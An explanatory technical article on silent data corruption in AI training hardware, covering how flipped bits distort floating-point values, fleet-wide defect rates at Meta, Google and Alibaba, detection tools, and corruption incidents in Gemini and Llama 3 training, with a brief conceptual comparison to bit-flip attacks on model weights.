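# Silent data corruption in large-scale AI training, compared with bit-flip attacks

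## What silent data corruption is and why it is compared with bit-flip attacks

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. The program keeps running, and the next calculation uses the wrong result. SDC affects every kind of computing, but it is especially troublesome in training large AI models, where thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks or months and constantly exchange results. One faulty chip can make the training error jump, corrupt saved copies of the model, or change the model's parameters without anyone noticing. Security researchers study a deliberate counterpart, the bit-flip attack, in which someone changes chosen bits in a model's stored parameters.

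*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. A GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training) occasionally made mistakes in a matrix multiplication while training a small language model. For one set of inputs, the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the GPU nearly always produced it. But sometimes, with the same program and the same inputs, it produced a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

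Such a chip may otherwise look normal. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters with healthy ones and found no difference in hardware exceptions, performance counters or status registers. Clock speeds and temperatures were also normal, and the GPUs' own counts of memory errors were unrelated to the wrong results. Training software often watches for infinities and for NaN ("not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result), so it might well catch the infinity, but it would miss the number close to zero.

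### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training changes the weights slightly at each step.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text, converted to numbers, through the model's layers. The core of a layer is the matrix multiplication Y = XW, where X is the inputs, W the weights and Y the outputs. These intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For each prediction, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

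The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes gradients. The gradient for a number is the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Starting from the gradient for a layer's outputs, G_Y, the chip computes two more matrix products:

$$G_W = X^{\top} G_Y, \qquad G_X = G_Y W^{\top}$$

G_W is the gradient for the layer's weights, and G_X goes to the previous layer, where the procedure repeats. So each such layer needs three large multiplications per step, and a defective multiplier can corrupt any of them.

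Large runs keep several copies of the model, called data-parallel replicas, which train on different data. Once every replica has its gradients, the chips average them over the network and all replicas receive the same average. With N replicas, an error of size ε in one replica's gradient enters the average as ε/N, so averaging reduces a modest error but not an infinite one. The error also reaches every replica, and because they all receive the same wrong average, their weights still agree with each other. Engineers at Meta describe two forms of the problem. In one, a NaN spreads from one accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) to the whole cluster and can halt it. In the other, gradients are wrong but within normal bounds, so the cluster exchanges them as if they were correct and training only appears to progress.

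Last comes the optimizer update. In its simplest form it subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

where η is the learning rate. Adam, the family of optimizers that most language-model training relies on, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. A wrong gradient therefore goes on influencing updates for some time after the step in which it arose.

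These numbers are kept for different lengths of time. The weights and the optimizer's running averages stay in the accelerator's main memory for the whole run, and from time to time the system saves them to disk as a checkpoint from which the run can restart. Activations usually stay in memory until the backward pass has used them, and then the next step overwrites them. Gradients last until the update. To calculate with any of these, the chip copies them from main memory through smaller, faster stores into the arithmetic units, then copies the results back. According to NVIDIA, its H100, a GPU common in recent training runs, has a 50-megabyte cache for this.

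On this basis, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of GPU defects, distinguishes wrong activations, which the training step uses and discards, from wrong weight gradients, which go straight into the model. This is correct for the values themselves but slightly understates the effect of wrong activations. The formula for G_W shows that the activations X are one of the two inputs to the weight gradient, so a wrong activation can change the weights before it is discarded. The size of that effect has to be measured. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that a large immediate deviation is not necessarily the most harmful one, because some errors fade as training goes on and others bias later updates. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes effects ranging from harmless numerical noise to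 a loss spike (a sudden rise in the training error), divergence or stalled progress.

### How one flipped bit changes a number

Much of that range comes from the way computers store fractions. A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation with three parts: one sign bit s, a group of exponent bits e that set the scale, and a group of mantissa bits m that set the digits. For ordinary values,

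$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-b} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^k}\right)$$

where k is the number of mantissa bits and b is a constant that belongs to the format (127 for FP32 and BF16, 15 for FP16). In these three formats an exponent of all ones stands for infinity or NaN.

FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 and FP16 use 16. BF16 keeps FP32's full exponent but drops most of its mantissa bits. FP16 keeps more mantissa bits than BF16 but has a much narrower range. FP8 uses 8 bits and has two common layouts, E5M2 and E4M3, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. Most large language models train largely in BF16, with FP32 for sums that are more sensitive to rounding error, and newer GPUs can run some layers in FP8.

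BF16 stores an exponent as its value plus 127, so 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, has an exponent field of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Its mantissa is all zeros. If the top exponent bit flips, the field becomes 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the lowest exponent bit flips instead, the field becomes 127 and the number becomes 1.0. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit multiplies 0.5 by 1 + 1/128, which gives about 0.504.

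| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | 0.5 after a flip in the top exponent bit | Lowest exponent bit | Lowest mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.0 | 0.50000006 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.0 | 0.504 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 32,768 | 1.0 | 0.5005 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 32,768 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 128 | 1.0 | 0.5625 |

The 0.504 is barely an error, because BF16 has no value between 0.5 and 0.504 and rounding routinely produces deviations nearly this large. The 1.7 × 10³⁸ is half the largest number that BF16 can hold. A further multiplication easily turns it into infinity, infinity minus infinity is NaN, and any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. This is disastrous for the run but easy to see. The 1.0 is wrong by a factor of two but looks like any other number, so a check on the range of values would not detect it.

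The effect of a flip also depends on the starting value. In any BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude, the top exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies an ordinary value by 2¹²⁸, or gives infinity or NaN if the magnitude is between 1 and 2. In numbers of magnitude 2 and above, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them to practically nothing. The weights of trained networks mostly lie well below 1 in magnitude, so flipping the top exponent bit nearly always makes them larger in magnitude. A defective arithmetic circuit can also output zero or corrupt several bits at once.

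### Why chips produce wrong results

In the blog Computer Architecture Today, computer scientist Dimitris Gizopoulos traces SDC to chips made with defects, chips that develop defects as they age, and chips that differ from each other in timing. Particles from outside the chip cause a much smaller share.

Test escapes are defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, estimates that about 5,000 chips per million in the company's data centers are test escapes, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects, and that about 1,000 per million can corrupt data silently. Part of the reason is economic, since manufacturers consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical. Testing every case is also infeasible. A circuit that multiplies two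 FP32 numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years, at a single temperature and voltage.

Temperature and supply voltage matter because they change how fast signals travel along every path in a chip. Between one tick of the chip's clock and the next, signals must pass through a chain of logic gates and settle before a register captures the result. Designers leave some slack, but a slightly weak transistor or wire slows the signal, and if the delay uses up the slack, the register captures an old or half-finished value. Different inputs send signals along different paths, some longer than others, so the error may appear for one pair of numbers and not for another. Tyagi and colleagues regard these timing-dependent defects as a critical concern in the most advanced chips.

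Ageing can also use up a path's spare slack, because years of use shift the voltage at which transistors switch and current slowly displaces the metal in the wires. It is not settled how much of the problem comes from this wear. Mitra and colleagues usually see failures long before the end of a chip's expected lifetime, and attribute them to weak spots present from the start that fail early in service. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their GPUs first failed around a year after deployment, and attribute those failures to cumulative degradation.

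A particle strike differs from a hardware defect because it leaves the chip undamaged. A cosmic ray or a trace of radioactivity in the packaging deposits charge in the chip and flips a stored bit, but the chip's next calculation comes out right. Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips caused by particle strikes. These figures count devices and, as Gizopoulos points out, do not give the number of wrong results, which depends on how often each chip uses its defective part under conditions that activate the defect.

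Engineers sort faults by how long they last. A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect. The textbook example is a wire stuck at 0, and even this causes errors only part of the time, because it does no harm whenever the correct value is 0 anyway. An intermittent fault is a permanent fault that shows only for certain data, temperatures, voltages or workloads. A transient fault is a one-off error on healthy hardware, such as a particle strike. (Usage varies. Meta's engineers file faults that depend on load or temperature under "transient errors", although the defect behind them may be lasting.)

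Operators can recover from a transient fault by restarting the training run from the last good checkpoint. After a permanent fault, they also have to find the faulty chip among thousands, because it will eventually corrupt the run again if it stays in the cluster.

### What error-correcting memory protects

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts an industry scheme with four possible outcomes of a hardware fault. The fault may leave the output unaffected, the hardware may detect and repair the error, the hardware may detect but not repair it, or the output may be wrong and the error undetected, which is SDC. Most memory errors fall into the two detected categories because of error-correcting codes (ECC).

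In the textbook version of ECC, the memory stores 8 check bits alongside every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a particular set of data bits is odd or even, and the sets overlap so that every data bit belongs to a different combination of them. When the chip reads the data back, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one data bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies that bit and the chip flips it back. Two flipped bits produce a pattern that shows there is an error but not where, and three or more can get through.

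NVIDIA lists correction of single-bit errors among the memory features of its recent GPU generations. According to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), when the A100 and H100 cannot correct an error, they terminate the programs using the faulty memory address, to stop the error from spreading, and take the address out of use. A training job may crash as a result, but the crash leaves an entry in the log. But Lei and colleagues found one GPU in which a single bit of a stored value flipped between the forward and backward passes without triggering ECC.

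Arithmetic is harder to protect than memory. Memory returns the data it was given, so check bits computed when the data is written are still valid when it is read. Multiplication produces a new number, and knowing whether each input has an odd or even number of 1 bits is not enough to determine the same for the product. Some other codes do work for multiplication, such as remainders after division by 3. For example, 14 and 23 both leave remainder 2, so their product must leave the same remainder as 2 × 2 = 4, which is 1, and 322 does. A single flipped bit changes a whole number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3, so this check would catch it. Some arithmetic units contain such checks, and Mitra and colleagues list their alarms among the ways Google finds defective chips. Floating-point units are harder to check this way because they round the product and discard digits that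 the check needs.

The general solution is to repeat the computation. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting errors requires twice the hardware or time, to compare two copies, and correcting them requires three times, to take a majority vote. Few buyers of AI chips would accept either, so only some parts of the hardware are protected. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study from Amazon, notes that ECC protects on-chip memory and parity checks protect the networks, but some hardware blocks have no such protection. ECC cannot catch the errors these blocks make. If a defective multiplier writes 1.0 where 0.5 should be, the memory computes correct check bits for 1.0 and stores the wrong number as valid data.

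Gizopoulos objects to the phrase "SDC detection" because a detected error is not silent. The training literature still uses the phrase for software checks that catch errors the hardware did not detect.

### The deliberate counterpart

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker deliberately changes bits in a model's stored weights to damage or alter the model. The attacker looks for the bits whose change has the greatest effect, and published attacks have needed to flip very few.

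Bit-flip attacks are compared with SDC because a corrupted value affects a model's computation in the same way whatever caused it. If a weight of 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸, the layers after it compute the same results whether a worn transistor or an attacker changed it. Research on accidental corruption, which uses real machines and long training runs, might therefore help estimate how much corruption from an attacker a model can withstand, and research on attacks might help operators identify the most harmful accidents. How far either inference holds depends on the answers to four questions.

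- Where does the error land? It may strike a stored weight, an activation, a gradient or the optimizer's running averages, and it may arise in memory or in an arithmetic unit.
- How many bits change, and in which positions?
- Does the error persist? The wrong value itself may last for a fraction of a second or for the rest of the model's life, and whatever caused it may or may not strike again.
- Did anyone choose it? A defect has a fixed place in the silicon and no connection with what the model's numbers mean, while an attacker can select a target by its effect.

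## Faulty processors in the server fleets of Meta, Google and Alibaba

Data-center operators first documented SDC on a large scale in central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run servers. The main public accounts, published between 2021 and 2023, describe chips that are now old, but these accounts still provide much of what the public knows about how many chips have defects that cause SDC. Meta also now runs the detection tools it developed for CPUs across its AI hardware.

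### Missing files at Meta

The best-known case began with files missing from a database at Meta. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) summarizes it, a year after Meta published the full account. Spark, a system that spreads data processing over many machines, was decompressing stored files for the database. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the result was zero. Some files that did have content never reached the database, but no program crashed and no log recorded an error.

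Engineers traced the losses to one machine and then to a single core. A CPU contains many cores, each of which can run its own program. The size calculation involved raising 1.1 to the 53rd power, which is about 156, but this core returned 0, so the software treated the file as empty. It raised 1.1 to the 52nd power correctly, so a quick test of the power function could easily have missed the fault.

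Dixit and colleagues report hundreds of distinct cases of silent data corruption at Meta. They also describe a chip that became faulty in service. It ran the same sequence of calculations once a day and gave the right answer for six months before it failed. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a chip will still work correctly six months later.

### Mercurial cores at Google

Hochschild and colleagues (2021) describe similar trouble at Google in *Cores that don't count*, and call a core that develops such errors "mercurial". The defect is often in one component of the processor, so a small code change can greatly raise or lower a program's reliability, depending on whether the new code uses that component. Updates to the processor's built-in low-level code do not always help.

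One mercurial core made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. A text encrypted and then decrypted on that core came back intact because the two mistakes canceled out, but decrypting it on another machine produced gibberish. Other symptoms at Google included damaged database indexes, which made the answer to a query depend on which copy of the database handled it.

The paper gives only a rough frequency of a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) that Google and Meta may have withheld exact numbers for business reasons.

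### Alibaba's count of a million processors

Wang and colleagues tested more than one million Alibaba Cloud processors in 28 data centers over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. They found 361 faulty processors per million, and the manufacturer confirmed the faults. Of these, 326 failed a test before their machine entered service. The other 35 failed later in regular tests, some after passing several earlier rounds.

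The rate of faulty processors ranged from 8 to 929 per million across chip designs, and it was no lower in newer designs than in older ones.

The team studied 27 of the faulty processors closely. The defect produced wrong arithmetic in 19 of them and affected the mechanisms that keep data consistent when several cores share it in the other eight. About half of the faulty processors had one defective core. In the rest, every core was affected, though error rates sometimes differed between cores by several orders of magnitude.

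Temperature mattered even within the range the manufacturer permits. On six of the 27 processors, the number of errors per minute, f, grew exponentially with the core temperature T:

$$\log_{10} f = a + bT$$

The constants a and b differ between defects, but for any one defect, each extra degree multiplies the error rate by the same factor. Some defects also caused errors only above a threshold temperature. One processor, which idled at about 45 °C, failed a particular test only above 59 °C. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors.

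This dependence on heat produced some confusing results. One core made errors only while other cores were busy, although they did not share its defective part. The cores shared cooling, so the busy ones heated the defective one. Another processor failed one test only if a more strenuous test had run just before. Heat was not the whole explanation, because errors also became more frequent when the team made the processor work harder at a nearly constant temperature.

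Wang and colleagues also recorded which bits flipped. In floating-point numbers, most flips were in the mantissa and they rarely affected the most significant bits, so the errors were usually small. About 80% of the errors in FP32 numbers changed the value by less than 5%. For a given processor and test program, the flips tended to recur at the same positions, and sometimes two or more bits flipped together. Many simulations of hardware errors instead assume that each bit flips independently and with equal probability.

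It is unclear how far this pattern applies to AI training. Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to the mantissa's more complicated circuitry and partly to the mantissa's length. BF16's mantissa is much shorter than FP32's, so a defect that affects the middle of a BF16 number is more likely to reach the exponent.

### What the three rates count

The three companies' figures look alike but have different denominators.

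| Company | Published rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 1 in 1,000 | Devices with SDC faults | Devices |
| Google | A few per several thousand | Defective cores | Machines |
| Alibaba | 361 per million (about 1 in 2,800) | Processors that failed a test | Processors |

Suppose Google's phrase means three defective cores per 3,000 machines, and each machine has two 16-core processors. That is 1,000 defective cores per million machines, or about 31 per million cores. If each defective core is in a different processor, it is also 500 faulty processors per million. Alibaba's figure also depends on whether processors or cores are counted. If all its processors had 16 cores, and half of the faulty ones were defective in every core and the rest in only one, 361 faulty processors per million would mean about 190 defective cores per million.

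Google's engineers regarded processors with several defective cores as rare. Wang and colleagues think they found more of them mainly because their tests are better at detecting consistency errors between cores.

The rates probably agree to within a factor of about three when counted per processor. Mitra and colleagues later estimated a rate in the same range, 1,000 per million, for Google's data centers. But all these figures depend on the tests used. Wang and colleagues know of defects that their 633 programs cannot find, and they acknowledge that there may be some false alarms.

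*Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the University of Athens and Meta, notes that there is no public data on how often programs in large fleets produce corrupted results. Alibaba's experiments suggest that a single rate would be hard to give. When the team repeated tests that a processor was known to fail, the rate ranged from one error per 100 minutes to hundreds per minute. In live service, one faulty processor caused 26 false reports of invalid data in about four and a half hours.

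### Finding the faulty chips

Meta used to test new CPUs for a few hours on arrival and then rely mainly on the hardware's own error reports. Because SDC triggers no such reports, the company had to keep testing CPUs throughout their working lives. Dixit and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

When a server is out of service for a software update or a repair, Fleetscanner tests it by running calculations with known answers. Ripple runs tests alongside live work, in bursts of at most a few hundred milliseconds. Dixit and colleagues compared the two on a large set of defects from one family of CPU faults.

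| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
| Machine time | 4 billion seconds in total | 100 million seconds a month |
| Share of the known faults it finds | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool finds | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

If Fleetscanner's four billion seconds accumulated evenly over about three years, it used roughly as much machine time per month as Ripple. But it took six months to find the 70% of faults that both tools found, and Ripple took two weeks, so Fleetscanner needed about 13 times as much testing for each of those faults. However, Fleetscanner can run longer and more disruptive tests, which find faults that short ones miss. The 7% of faults that only Ripple found appear when a core switches rapidly between test and normal work, which a long uninterrupted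 test does not reproduce.

Meta's engineering blog (2022) simplifies this result, stating that only out-of-service tests can detect the last 30% of faults, but in the paper that 30% includes the 7% that only Ripple finds. Both percentages count only faults that at least one of the two tools detected.

Alibaba's standard procedure tested every processor for 10.55 hours every three months, which took up 0.488% of the processor's working time. In a fleet of a million processors, that is equivalent to losing the output of nearly 4,900. In one group of tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault.

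Wang and colleagues therefore built a system called Farron, which spends most of its testing time on tests that have found faults before. It also slows the workload briefly when a chip gets unusually hot, to prevent errors that appear only at high temperatures. In a trial on six faulty processors, Farron cut a round of tests to about an hour and still found more of the known errors. Its total overhead was at most 0.145% of capacity. However, the team already knew these processors' faults, which favors a method that relies on past findings. The test that would catch a new kind of defect might well be one that Farron runs less often.

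A third approach, Meta's Hardware Sentinel, needs no tests. It analyzes the exceptions that ordinary programs trigger when something goes wrong, such as an attempt to use an invalid memory address. A software bug should cause such failures on any core that runs the program, so if they concentrate on one core, the hardware is the more likely cause. In July 2025 Meta reported that Hardware Sentinel outperforms its testing-based methods by 41%, but did not explain what the percentage measures. The method depends on a defect causing visible failures at least occasionally, so it would probably miss a core that only ever produced plausible wrong numbers.

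Meta still tests its fleet for faulty processors. According to its 2025 account, Fleetscanner covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, compared with every five to six months in 2022, and Ripple covers it within days. But Wang and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the Alibaba study, describe the existing strategies against CPU SDC as inefficient in their later article, *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*.

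### The same defects in AI accelerators

The problem has since become an industry-wide concern. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data-center hardware, announced a working group on SDC in *Computing's Hidden Menace*. The group's members include Meta, Google, Microsoft and the chip companies Intel, Arm, AMD and NVIDIA. Experts from several of these companies later wrote a white paper on SDC in AI for the project. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, an article promoting proteanTecs' chip-monitoring products, summarizes the paper. According to this summary, AI accelerators are more exposed because they often run near the limits of their power supply and cooling, where voltage dips and heat can combine to cause errors.

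The effect of a defect also depends on which circuit it is in. Chatzopoulos and colleagues point out that a lasting defect in the logic that decodes or schedules instructions usually crashes the program. A defect in a floating-point unit mostly affects data, so the program is more likely to finish with a wrong result. Floating-point units take up much of the chip area in AI accelerators.

Training also changes the consequences. Servers in an ordinary fleet mostly do separate jobs, so a faulty one corrupts its own work and whatever later relies on it. In a training run, the accelerators work in lockstep: they must exchange gradients before any of them can finish the step. The run is therefore exposed to every faulty chip in the cluster. If a share p of all chips is defective, the chance that a cluster of N chips contains at least one is

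$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

At Meta's rate of one defective chip in a thousand, 10,000 chips would include ten defective ones on average, and the probability P of at least one is above 99.99%. At Alibaba's rate of 361 per million, P is 97%. It is about 29% for the 35 per million that Alibaba found only after machines had entered service.

These figures are rough, because two of the three rates come from CPUs and the formula treats defects as independent. A training cluster usually uses a single accelerator model, so a fleet-wide average may be a poor estimate for it. If accelerator models differ as much as Alibaba's CPU designs did, P for 10,000 chips could range from 8% to more than 99.9%.

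The CPU detection methods also become harder to apply. A short test on an ordinary server slows one machine, but in lockstep training a pause on one accelerator can make all the others wait. Failure signals are less informative too, because once a NaN has spread through the cluster, every chip shows the same symptom. Zheng and colleagues found that generic GPU tests miss many defective devices.

When a NaN spreads, Meta's engineers first do a binary search, running a few training steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they find a small group that still produces the NaN. Starting from 1,024 nodes (servers), ten halvings would isolate one faulty node if the fault appeared every time. If it appeared in only nine out of ten trials, the chance that all ten halvings would succeed is about 35%. Wrong gradients within the normal range are even harder to trace, because their effects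 may take weeks or months to become noticeable, and the result of the search can vary with the training data and cluster size.

Meta lists several other measures but gives no detection rates for them. Engineers can run a few steps of a model known to train correctly, although this misses faults that only other data would trigger. They can save checkpoints more often, which limits how much work is lost and helps narrow down where the corruption started. Gradient clipping, which forces gradients back into a set range, can catch some NaNs and extreme values, but it does not change a wrong gradient within that range.

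The most thorough measure on Meta's list uses spare "shadow" nodes to repeat randomly chosen training steps. If a shadow node's result differs from a live node's, training stops, engineers investigate only those nodes, and the rest of the cluster resumes with replacements. This method could catch a wrong gradient that looks normal, but only if the fault occurs during one of the repeated steps. It also requires extra machines, more data traffic and major changes to the training software.

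## Corrupted computations in the training of Gemini and Llama 3

AI developers rarely publish what goes wrong with their hardware during training. Most of the published figures come from short passages in Google's and Meta's reports on their models.

### Google's estimate for the first Gemini

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on a large number of TPUs, the accelerators it designs, in several data centers. In *Gemini* (2023), Google's engineers call SDC events "extremely rare" but expect them to affect training at this scale every week or two.

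This is an expectation rather than a count, and Google did not give the number of chips, so outsiders cannot convert it into a rate per chip. It is also unclear what Google counts as an event. Glenn Lockwood, a high-performance computing specialist, points out that Google does not explain exactly how it detected the corruption, or whether it detected every error or only those in the bits that change a number most.

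Google ran SDC scanners on idle machines to find faulty ones. It also reserved a few 64-chip blocks in each group of 4,096 chips, partly as standbys that could take over immediately.

Google's other method was deterministic replay, which means rerunning a computation under conditions in which healthy hardware must produce identical bits. Training does not normally meet these conditions, because accelerators add long lists of numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can vary, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In BF16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it down to 256 each time, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Google made its whole training system deterministic, so that engineers could suspect the hardware if two runs of the same step differed.

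Google also kept several copies of the model's state in memory and, after a machine failed, restarted training from an intact copy instead of a checkpoint on disk. Together with other changes, this raised the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85% to 97%. The copies help less against SDC, because a wrong gradient affects all of them and engineers then need a state saved before the corruption.

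### Replaying suspicious steps in Gemini 2.5

On earlier large runs, Google sometimes needed many hours to find a machine with SDC. Training stopped in the meantime, and afterwards the engineers had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 newer TPUs, they introduced what *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls split-phase SDC detection:

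1. One central program coordinates all the accelerators and monitors the training metrics.
2. If the metrics for a step look suspicious, the system immediately repeats that step deterministically.
3. It compares checksums of intermediate results from each device. A checksum here is a short fingerprint of a large set of numbers, which almost certainly changes if any of the numbers do.
4. A mismatch leads to the faulty device, and the system removes it from the run.

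A wrong result soon spreads to other devices, so the earliest mismatch presumably identifies the source. According to Google, the system takes no more than a few minutes to find accelerators that start to show intermittent SDC.

The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these replays confirmed hardware corruption. The share of steps with confirmed corruption was therefore

$$0.0025 \times 0.06 = 0.00015$$

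or 0.015%, about one step in 6,700. Google does not give the total number of steps. A run of 100,000 steps would have had 250 replays and 15 confirmed corruptions. If each step took 20 seconds, there would be four or five corrupted steps a week. That is more than one event every week or two, but the chips were different, and a single faulty chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it.

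The true share of corrupted steps is probably higher than 0.015%, because an error too small to disturb the metrics never triggers a replay. A replay could also miss a defect that produces the same error every time, like the one in a Google processor core that consistently encrypted data incorrectly. If the same chip repeats the step, both results are wrong in the same way and the checksums match. Google does not say whether it moves the work to other chips for the replay.

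Replays for suspected silent data corruption added only about 0.25% to the number of steps, while around 4.5% of all computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model.

### Why a loss spike is weak evidence of a hardware fault

Of the steps Google replayed, 94% had no hardware corruption. This share depends on how readily the system flags steps for replay, and Google does not specify which metrics trigger a replay. But a sudden rise in the loss would be an obvious trigger, and loss spikes have several causes unrelated to faulty chips.

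Unusual training data is one cause of a rise in the loss. If a batch contains long strings of random characters, for example, the model predicts them badly and the loss rises for that batch. The batch may also produce a large gradient that pushes the weights to worse values, which keeps the loss high for a while.

The learning rate can also be too high. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as L = ½aw², where a measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is aw, so one update gives

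$$w \leftarrow w - \eta a w = (1 - \eta a)\,w$$

If ηa is greater than 2, the factor in brackets is below −1, and every step moves the weight further from zero, where the loss is lowest. In a real model, the curvature changes during training, so a learning rate that has worked for weeks can become too high.

Numerical problems can also occur on healthy hardware. The largest number in FP16 is 65,504, and anything much larger becomes infinity. While training Llama 3, Meta's engineers found several numerical problems by comparing the loss under different ways of dividing the work among GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). They fixed these problems in software and summed gradients in FP32.

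The shape of the loss curve gives some evidence of whether hardware is at fault. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, an account from the AI startup Adept, attribute most slow divergences to mistakes in the training setup. They consider a sudden NaN much stronger evidence of a hardware problem, because modern language models almost never go from normal to NaN in one step without one. This was less true when FP16 was common, since a NaN could mean that a number had become too large. They are most afraid of a curve that looks normal, because one of the billions of numbers behind it may have changed without anyone noticing.

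A better test is to rerun the same steps deterministically from a checkpoint. A spike caused by the data, the learning rate or rounding will recur at the same step, while one caused by an intermittent fault will usually disappear or move. Lockwood recommends a similar test but treats a recurring loss spike as a sign of SDC, which is right only if the hardware repeats its mistake. Running the steps on different machines would show whether the hardware caused the spike.

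### How Adept found its faulty machine

Adept's engineers first noticed their problem when a large training run produced a NaN. When they restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, the run produced another NaN at a different step. This was suspicious, but the run was not deterministic, so they could not yet rule out ordinary rounding differences.

The engineers then made the training deterministic. The runs now matched exactly until the first NaN, which still appeared at a different step each time. One run produced no NaN, but its loss differed slightly from the loss in every previous run. The engineers took this as proof of a hardware fault. They also realized that they would never have noticed such a small difference in an ordinary run, and wondered whether it had happened before. The ECC memory error counters showed nothing unusual.

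The engineers found the faulty machine by running the same deterministic training job separately on every node and comparing the results. One node's results differed from the others' within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, the main run continued for weeks without a NaN. A test that checked only matrix multiplication sometimes missed faulty machines that this method caught, because a training job also uses the links between chips and many other circuits.

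In Adept's later experience, errors usually appeared within 1,000 seconds, rarely took up to 10,000 and almost never took longer. These figures cover only faults that the test eventually found. The Alibaba processor that failed a test only above 59 °C could have passed it for days at a lower temperature.

Adept also added a check to its normal training runs. All data-parallel replicas should have identical weights and optimizer averages, so at regular intervals each machine calculated a checksum of its copy and compared it with the others. This catches an error in one machine's optimizer update, but not a wrong gradient, which affects all the machines equally.

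The engineers expected a faulty machine's checksum to differ from all the others. Sometimes it did, but in one case a third of the machines had one checksum and the other two thirds had a different one. That many machines could not have made the same mistake independently.

The way the machines add up their gradients explained this. They form a ring and divide the gradients into chunks. In the first phase, partial sums travel around the ring and each machine adds its own contribution, until every machine holds the finished sum for one chunk. In the second phase, the finished chunks travel around the ring and each machine copies them. For example, if a finished chunk starts at machine 1 of 12 and changes on the way from machine 8 to machine 9, machines 9 to 12 copy the wrong value and the first eight have the right one. An error in the first phase would have given all the machines the same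 wrong sum, and the checksums would have agreed.

The check needs duplicate copies, but many large runs save memory by splitting the weights and optimizer averages among machines, which leaves nothing to compare. Llama 3's training split the optimizer averages this way.

### Six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3

Meta published a count of what interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times. Forty-seven of these stops were planned. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks down the other 419 by cause:

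| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| All other causes | 72 | 17.2% |

(Meta's own table has 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35.3% of 419.)

Six interruptions in 54 days, or one every nine days, seems close to Google's estimate for Gemini, but Meta's table includes only errors that stopped the job and were then attributed to SDC. A slightly wrong gradient would not have stopped the job. Meta may also have recorded a crash caused by corruption as a faulty GPU or as one of seven timeouts of unknown cause. Even the six are uncertain, because Meta's engineers class SDC as a suspected rather than confirmed hardware problem.

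Meta also saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to correct a diverging run, so any corruption it missed probably did no dramatic damage. Such corruption could still have made the model slightly worse, and there is no way to tell without an uncorrupted run for comparison. Meta later described training as resilient to only a limited subset of SDC.

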